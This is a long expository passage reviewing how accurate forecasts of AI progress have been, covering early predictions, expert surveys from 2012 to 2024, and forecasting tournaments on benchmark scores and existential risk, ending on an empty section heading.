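In a 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous predictions in detail, including those of Dreyfus and Kurzweil. The first was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Minsky, Shannon and two others proposed that ten people spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions, and they expected "a significant advance" on at least one.

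Armstrong and colleagues argue that a careful reader in 1955 should have found the Dartmouth proposal more credible than Dreyfus's attack on AI ten years later. The organisers had built working computers and theories, and they divided the problem sensibly. Computers could already do calculations that only highly skilled people had done before, so nobody had reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. The organisers were experts with good feedback on one kind of problem, and they assumed that the same methods would solve a different kind.

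The other two cases were arguments about AI rather than forecasts of dates. The philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 holds that a program could converse perfectly without understanding anything. Armstrong and colleagues drew from it the testable claim that programs built from hand-written symbols would fail, because labelling a symbol "red" doesn't give a machine the concept of red. The field's later move away from such programs supports this claim. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would try to improve themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues accept that AI systems could do this, but think further assumptions are needed to show that they very probably would, since plenty of intelligent people don't seek power.

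They advise splitting a prediction into parts and judging each on its own evidence. For example, many forecasters used Moore's law to estimate when computers would match the brain's processing power, and gave that as the date for AI. Decades of data support the trend in computing, but the claim that enough computing power will produce AI rests only on the forecaster's judgement and deserves less trust.

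They also separate "grind", which more work and money will reliably finish, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. Nobody could sensibly predict when it would be solved, and a proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. A forecaster who treats AI as grind therefore has to show that no new ideas are needed.

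This is sensible advice, but five cases chosen for their fame can't show that following it makes forecasts more accurate. Armstrong and colleagues admit that their tools give only weak evidence of a prediction's quality, since the Dartmouth prediction would have scored better on them than Dreyfus's.

### Why failed predictions say little about the date

Until a technology arrives, every prediction whose date has passed must have been premature. People often cite the failed predictions of human-level AI as a reason to expect it late or never, but every prediction whose date had passed by 2012 would have failed whether human-level AI would arrive in 2030 or in 2300. Someone who predicted in 1987 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years would have been right, even though the same prediction had failed twenty years earlier.

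The failed forecasts are also few, and most of the early ones came from a handful of people who knew each other's work. Muehlhauser notes that the database contains only three individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992. The sample is probably also biased toward early dates. MIRI has acknowledged that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to publish a prediction, and AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people.

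The years without success do carry some information, and a simple rule gives a rough measure of how much. Suppose someone in 1956 gave human-level AI a 2% chance of arriving in the first year. After n years of failure, a variant of Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, gives a chance of 1/(50 + n) for the next year. By the end of 2012, n was 57, so the yearly chance had fallen by roughly half, to 1/107, or about 0.9%. The number of people who had expected AI by then does not affect this result.

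The same rule gives about a 21% chance that human-level AI arrives between 2013 and 2040, or 30% if the starting figure is 10% instead of 2%. This is only a crude baseline because the rule uses no information about computers, but experts who give a very different figure should be able to say why.

Failed predictions are evidence mainly about the people who made them. Good's changes to his predicted date were a reason to discount his next one. But most people forecasting AI in 2012 had no failed predictions of their own, because none of their dates had arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

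### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Polling a defined group of people avoids some of the bias in published predictions. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming no major disruption to science. HLMI meant a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is easier to meet than the definition in later surveys.

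| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

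The years are medians and exclude respondents who answered "never" (4% at the 50% probability level and 16.5% at the 90% level).

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. AGI conference participants supplied 42% of the answers, and the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had done the same, so they pressed 28 people who had not replied. Only three answered, too few to show whether that had happened.

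The median dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2020 to 2024, have passed without a machine that met the definition. This should happen nine times in ten if the forecasts are right, so it is little evidence for or against them. The median dates for a 50% chance are still well in the future.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%. The language models of the next decade came from combining those last three, each of which most respondents had left out.

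## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom's poll relied heavily on people who attended AGI conferences. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016, avoids this by inviting everyone with a recent paper at certain leading venues if the team can find an address, including people who have never given human-level AI much thought. Most of the dates respondents gave are still in the future, but enough has happened to check some of their shorter-term forecasts, and at least one thing they expected in the 2040s has already happened.

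### Who takes part

In the first two rounds, Grace's team wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. The table gives the years by which the combined forecast reached a 10% and a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI |
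|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 |

HLMI is defined more strictly here, to cover every task rather than most professions. Respondents had to exclude tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and estimate when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone used it. They also had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

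A fourth round in late 2024 drew 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends with "sooner than we thought". Another group ran a follow-up in 2019, but that group reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so most of its results aren't comparable, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

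The 15% response rate is below the median of 26% found in an analysis of 199 surveys, but according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that analysis would predict only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 got 4%. It matters more whether the people who answered differ from those who didn't. Grace's team paid respondents (about 2,000 got $50 each), sent several reminders, and described the subject vaguely as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the final page, so few people quit because the questions annoyed them.

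Some bias remains. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who responded expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A fully representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. Researchers with a special interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines may have been keener to take part, but only about 10% of respondents reported such an interest.

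### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. They then average the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

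That date can be one that nobody chose. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2060, and another gives it 10% by 2060 and 50% by 2120. Their average in 2060 is 50%, so 2060 becomes the group's date, although one of them thinks HLMI will very likely exist by then and the other thinks it very likely won't. Low percentages are even harder to interpret. The 2023 curve reaches 10% in 2027, which could mean that every respondent saw a 10% chance, or that a tenth of them were certain and the rest saw no chance.

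The individual curves varied widely. A larger sample in 2023 let Grace and her colleagues estimate the average more precisely than in 2022, but this didn't mean that researchers agreed more. Many respondents seem not to have known how far apart their forecasts were. When the team asked a subset how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

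Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and pointed out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls. For instance, every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come, as some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did.

The method of combining the curves can matter more. If a third researcher joins the two above and agrees with the later dates, the average probability for 2060 falls from 50% to 37%, while the median falls to 10%. Neither method is mistaken. The average gives weight to a confident minority, while the median ignores how confident that minority is. Other choices hardly matter. AI Impacts first reported the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. Adamczewski released open-source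 code, so anyone can try different choices on the data.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Before combining the answers, Grace's team tests whether the wording of the question changes them. A randomly chosen half of the respondents estimate the years by which an event will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimate the probability that it will happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. If the wording makes no difference, the two halves should on average produce the same curve.

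Researchers' forecasts differed depending on whether they were asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, those who supplied years put the 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it in 2057. The earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight to produce the published date of 2047.

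One possible reason for the gap is that the numbers on the form act as hints. A person asked for a probability 50 years from now may assume that 50 years is a sensible period to consider. A person asked to name the year for a 50% probability gets no such hint and may have a shorter period in mind. Whatever the cause, nobody has an independent reason to believe the compromise date of 2047. If one wording is right, 2047 is off by seven or ten years, depending on which one, even before counting any mistakes about AI.

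### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The gap is even larger between two questions that should have nearly the same answer. Some respondents were asked about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were again supposed to consider only feasibility.

| 2023 round | Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance |
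|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

If a job is a collection of tasks, then machines that are better at every task are also better at every job. The date forecast for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The gap was more than sixty years in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. The group's forecasts were inconsistent, though individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two questions.

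Grace and her colleagues say they can't account for the 69-year difference, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. That could explain some of the difference, but respondents would have had to expect an extraordinary amount of disruption for it to explain all 69 years. People may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have imagined employers replacing everyone, despite the instructions.

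The most plausible explanation is the order of the questions. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first probably led them to give a later date for full automation. If so, the answers about occupations may be the more considered ones, but they also look rough. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation were 50, 100 and 200 years. Such round figures suggest that many respondents meant little more than "a very long time".

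When researchers were asked in 2023 which occupations would be hardest to automate, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under "Computer and Mathematical" occupations. Science came next with 77, then healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts, media and sport with 39. The most common choice was therefore work like their own. Three years later, programming and mathematics are among the areas where AI has advanced most, while it lags in manual work.

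Newspapers and policy papers that quote the survey usually need a single date, and 2047 is convenient. Anyone who quotes 2047 should also give 2116, because the same survey produced both dates and there is no good argument for ignoring either.

### Grading the 2016 milestones

Besides HLMI, the 2016 survey asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In early 2023 Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked which of these tasks AI had done and scored the experts' median forecasts. He first reported a Brier score of 0.19 and later revised it to 0.21. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

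The forecasts were reasonably well timed. By Levermore's count, the experts had expected nine of the milestones by then, and ten had happened. He also calculated that the score would have been 0.26 if the experts had expected everything 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, both worse than a coin toss.

The experts look less impressive at predicting which milestones would come first. If ten of 32 tasks were done, someone who had given every task a 31% chance would have scored about 0.215, almost the same as the experts. Nobody in 2016 could have known to choose 31%, but the comparison suggests that most of the experts' advantage over a coin toss came from getting the overall pace right.

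The score also depends on whether a few debatable milestones count as met. One was to beat the best players of the computer game StarCraft II at least half the time, using video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, but that ranking doesn't show that it could beat the top professionals half the time, and it received information from the game in a more convenient form than video. Another milestone was to transcribe speech in various accents, in a noisy place, as well as a typical person. By late 2022 the best software could do this on some recordings but not others, so the verdict depends on which recordings the grader considers.

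Such disputes are enough to explain the revision. With 32 milestones, changing the verdict on one that the experts had given a 20% chance moves the average score by 0.6/32, or about 0.02. A difference between 0.19 and 0.21 is therefore almost no evidence of how well the experts forecast. The finding that they had the pace about right is more reliable, because changing one or two verdicts would not overturn it.

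However, Levermore's grading came out around the time of GPT-4 and could detect only certain kinds of error. A milestone the experts expected in the 2040s counted in their favour in 2023 simply because it hadn't happened yet.

### Milestones from the 2023 round

By 2023 the list had grown to 39 tasks, and about 250 people estimated each one. They gave all but a few tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The table compares six of the predictions with the situation in late 2026.

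| Task | Year of a 50% chance | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune an open language model without help | By 2028 | Done |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 | Done |
| Write a song that passes for a new one by a popular musician | By 2028 | Disputed |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not done |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 | Disputed |
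| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Done |

Coding agents in 2026 do the first two routinely. Both arrived before the 50% date, but not early enough to count against the forecast, since about half of all events should arrive before that date.

The song is hard to judge because the standard is high. Music generators produce convincing songs in a given style, but people who know the musician's work are harder to fool than casual listeners. The machine learning paper is also hard to judge. In 2025 reviewers accepted a paper written by an AI system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, but for a workshop, which has lower standards than the main conference. A strict grader would wait for more evidence. Even so, a prediction of 2042 now looks much too late, because only the quality of AI-written papers is still in dispute.

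Researchers had forecast that AI would meet the theorem-proving standard in 22 years, but it took about three. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one of many results that meet it. A system from the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the kinds of problem on which quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system then improved the result twice. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the 2024 round did no better on famous open problems, for which the median date was about 2054.

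The forecast dates seem to be consistently too late, at least for work done on a computer. One miss of this size among 39 tasks would not discredit the forecasts by itself, because the combined curves are wide and a task with a 50% date of 2045 still had some chance of arriving by 2026. The true gaps are, if anything, larger than the table shows. Researchers were asked when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to, so a task may become "feasible" well before anyone demonstrates it.

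Wiring a house is the exception. No robot does it yet, so we can't say whether the forecast of 2040 is early or late. The same is true of the forecast for HLMI. The 10% date from the 2016 survey has passed without such a machine, but that is little evidence either way, as with Müller and Bostrom's 10% dates.

### The 13-year shift

The most common complaint about the survey is that the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. Critics argue that a forecast that can move 13 years in little more than a year can't have contained much information.

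The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March partly explains the change between the two surveys. The wording doesn't explain it, because the questions were almost identical. Even the version of the question that produced the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, which was sooner than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Inviting researchers from four more venues made no noticeable difference to opinions.

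The shift is also less dramatic as a proportion. The expected wait fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. The same proportional cut moves a distant date by more years than a near one. If a researcher decided that AI was progressing fast enough to cut every wait by a third, a task that seemed six years away in 2022 would move from 2028 to 2027, while HLMI would move about 12 years earlier. The survey found roughly this pattern. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year earlier.

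The lack of movement in the six years before that is harder to excuse. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, even though language models had gone from a minor specialism to one of the field's main subjects. Already in 2016, 65% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first. In hindsight, the researchers probably reacted too little before 2022, and the jump in 2023 was partly catching up.

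Sarma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the earlier dates continue the old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The survey gives some evidence against this, because such a habit would keep the distance constant, and it shrank from 45 years to 37 and then to 24. But 24 years is within the habitual range, so ruling out the habit would take several more rounds of the survey.

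The effect of the wording is a better reason not to rely on the date. Two versions of one question gave answers 17 years apart, and two questions that should have had the same answer gave dates 69 years apart. Both gaps are larger than the shift that people complain about. Asking more people doesn't help if the wording skews all their answers in the same way. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the questions. When Grace's team asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much funding, data or cheap computing, suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%.

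AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* that individual forecasts vary so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, and that the combined figures are rough estimates. Grace and her colleagues also describe the respondents as experts in AI research who may lack skill at forecasting. They argue that governments have to make decisions about AI anyway. Deciding whether to regulate a technology or speed up its development involves guessing its future, and they think the guesses of thousands of people who know the subject are often better than the unstated guess of the responsible official. They add that the survey disproved a common claim that nobody working in AI worried about catastrophe. In every round through 2023, the median respondent gave a chance of at least 5% to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

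That defence justifies using the survey as good evidence of what researchers believe and how their beliefs are changing. The 2016 milestones also suggest that their forecasts a few years ahead had some value. But neither point justifies planning around 2047. A government that took the survey seriously in 2022 would have assumed that AI was decades away from doing original mathematics. It would have learned more from how widely the researchers disagreed.

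Comparing survey rounds gives a slightly imprecise measure of how researchers' beliefs have changed, because each round surveys people who have published recently, and in a fast-growing field many of them are new. Some of any shift may come from newcomers with different opinions instead of researchers changing their minds. Separating the two requires asking the same people the same questions repeatedly, which the Forecasting Research Institute has since begun to do with a standing panel.

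## Two forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022

Most of the dates forecast in surveys of AI researchers are still far off. In two tournaments held in 2021 and 2022, forecasters predicted AI test scores only a few years ahead, so their forecasts can already be compared with results. The tournaments also allow a comparison between AI specialists and skilled generalists on the same questions.

### Steinhardt's contest

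In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had released, requires the system to produce its own answers to problems from mathematics contests. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested whether a system could recognise what was happening in a video and whether it could identify pictures that had been altered to cause mistakes. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

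| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges meant to contain the result nine times in ten. The MATH and MMLU results were both above these ranges. AI did worse than forecast only on altered pictures.

The size of the MATH error was partly due to chance, because Google published the record score, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. If Google had waited one more day, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. But the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the pace, since they didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025. Even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt in 2021, because it implied much faster progress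 than he expected.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. They were paid only about $20 per question on average, and on some questions Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said the limit might explain the miss on MMLU but very probably not the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, made with software that didn't have the limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50% in 2026, but it passed 50% in 2022. Low pay and awkward software therefore can't explain most of the error.

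The forecasters might have done better by looking at how scores on earlier benchmarks changed soon after release. One reader of Steinhardt's post cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One example doesn't establish how often this happens. But few people had yet tried to build a system to do well on MATH, so the low scores of 2021 were weak evidence that the test would stay hard, and the forecasters should have given much wider ranges.

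### Steinhardt's own forecasts

Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters, but he had no written forecasts to check, so in July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so both were close to what he expected. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than his.

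Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far above their range. Their median MMLU forecast in July was 72.5%, which Steinhardt had publicly called too low because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

His own forecast on MATH started from the recent trend, which would have taken the score to 85% after another year. He guessed that progress would be about 60% as fast, since it usually slows after the first big gains on a benchmark, and this gave 71%. He also listed specific improvements that researchers might make, most of which happened, though he forgot that larger models would also learn from more data. Two good forecasts could be luck, but that is less likely because his reasons were mostly right.

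Steinhardt then ranked himself and Metaculus first, followed by the second tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind's forecasters. The experts' and superforecasters' places were provisional, because their tournament had asked about scores in 2024 and he had to judge them against Metaculus's latest forecasts instead of results. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile.

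The experts' performance made him more optimistic about his own profession. He had earlier judged researchers by what they said in casual conversation, whereas these experts had written down probabilities with some money at stake. He also warned that researchers who volunteer forecasts may forecast better than those who don't.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the second tournament from June to October 2022 to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and to find out whether people who disagreed about those risks could persuade each other. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts.

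*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Finally, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated the questions again before updating their forecasts.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't work well when the question is whether humanity will be extinct by 2100. Forecasters who correctly predict extinction can't collect their winnings, and those who predict survival have to wait until 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the prize money therefore rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and accurate guesses about what other participants would predict. The organisers hope that the last of these, called reciprocal scoring,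 can identify reliable forecasters before the outcome is known, but it can also reward someone for guessing a mistake that everyone else is making.

The discussion didn't produce agreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The groups disagreed most about AI, which the experts gave a 3% chance of causing extinction and the superforecasters about 0.4%.

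Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when there is little risk that events will soon prove them wrong. The format may also have contributed, since some participants said feedback often took more than a week to arrive and written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects.

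Neither group was a random sample of its kind. According to comments on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. The tournament's "experts" therefore worked on AI risk or a related subject, but did not necessarily build AI systems.

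### What they expected of AI

The tournament had 59 questions, or 172 if each part of a question, such as a different deadline, counts separately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had put on the AI progress that happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

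| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians write full proofs. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, three years after Minerva's MATH score came out in mid-2022. Forecasters on Metaculus had also expected this to take longer. According to a reader of Steinhardt's first post, their expected wait fell from about ten years to about seven when Minerva's score came out.

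The superforecasters erred partly because they hadn't kept up with the news. Their first forecasts, from around July 2022, gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. The experts were more likely to have heard about Minerva's result. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". McCluskey also found that many superforecasters took the recent advances for more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. They had some reason to think so, given AI's history, but the rising test scores were better evidence about the next two years.

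Some of the information wasn't public. A person who entered both tournaments later wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the model's release. Outsiders could not have known that score, however good their judgement, but they could have allowed for the possibility that laboratories had better unreleased models, and given higher scores more weight.

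### Hydrogen, carbon capture and two simple rules

On climate technology, the forecasters made the opposite mistake. They expected too much progress, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

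The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. In all six of these comparisons, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps people who work on a technology expect more from it, whether or not they are right. With so few questions, that is only a guess, but it would also explain why neither group was more accurate overall.

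Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is roughly the gap between an average performer and someone in the bottom 3%.

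The typical participant nevertheless failed to beat two baseline forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But assuming no change would have been useless for forecasting Olympiad gold, which no AI system had won, so the overall result shouldn't be applied to AI.

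Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters would have. There was weak evidence that these medians beat assuming no change, but none that they beat extrapolating the trend. Taking the median could not correct the forecasts about AI, because the participants had mostly erred in the same direction.

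### Whether four AI questions are enough

People who cite the tournament often conclude that superforecasters are bad at forecasting AI. The strength of the evidence for that conclusion depends on how much the four AI questions count as separate tests.

Suppose each percentage in the table of AI results is the chance a group gave to progress at least as fast as what actually occurred. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The superforecasters' four figures were all 20.1% or lower. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get four figures that low only about once in 600 times (0.201⁴). The experts' figures were all 43.5% or lower, which would happen about once in 28 times.

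The questions were not independent, though. GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023, and a version of it with extra training set the MATH record the same year. GPT-4 also reportedly cost $63 million to train, well above the superforecasters' median of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024. Anyone who failed to foresee the rapid improvement of large language models would have got all of these wrong. If the four questions amount to a single test, the averages in the table are a better guide. A well-calibrated forecaster would be at least as surprised as the superforecasters about 10% of the time, and as the experts about 25% of the time. The questions were probably neither fully independent nor a single test, so the results are good evidence against the superforecasters' AI forecasts and only weak evidence against the experts'.

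Steinhardt's contest adds some support, since different forecasters made the same kind of error a year earlier. But it used two of the same benchmarks, and its forecasters expected too much progress on altered pictures. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus also found weak signs that users there expected too much progress. Forecasters therefore did not always underestimate AI, and the tendency to do so may not have lasted. The median forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were much closer to that year's test scores.

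Another objection is that test scores can exaggerate what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues note that answers to many widely used benchmarks have leaked into models' training data. That may have helped some models on MMLU, but the Olympiad sets new problems every year, and its result surprised the forecasters most.

In the 2021 and 2022 tournaments, skilled generalists greatly underestimated how fast language models would improve at tests and mathematics, and people who followed the field underestimated it less. This is some reason to prefer specialists' forecasts of AI test scores over the next few years, but little reason to prefer their views on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and no reason to prefer their forecasts of hydrogen prices. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect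 fit for long-term questions. The same caution applies to experts whose only advantage so far is on short-term questions.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

So far, short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust, though the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A government deciding between the experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4% for extinction caused by AI would get almost no help from these scores.

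One reason may be that the test was too weak. Only 38 questions had resolved, some of them closely related, so luck had a large effect on who scored well. A moderate link between accuracy and beliefs about risk might not have shown up.

A more basic reason is that the short-term questions didn't measure what the participants disagreed about. The people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators and differed mainly over what would happen once AI became very capable. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI rose only from about 0.4% to 1%. A superforecaster could therefore admit being wrong about the speed of progress and still think extinction was very unlikely. In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the institute asked a few participants again, and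 most kept their earlier estimates.

People may also struggle to express such small risks precisely. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. The effect is probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to working with probabilities, but the institute didn't test this in the tournament.

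The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

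## Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 about AI test scores and mathematics

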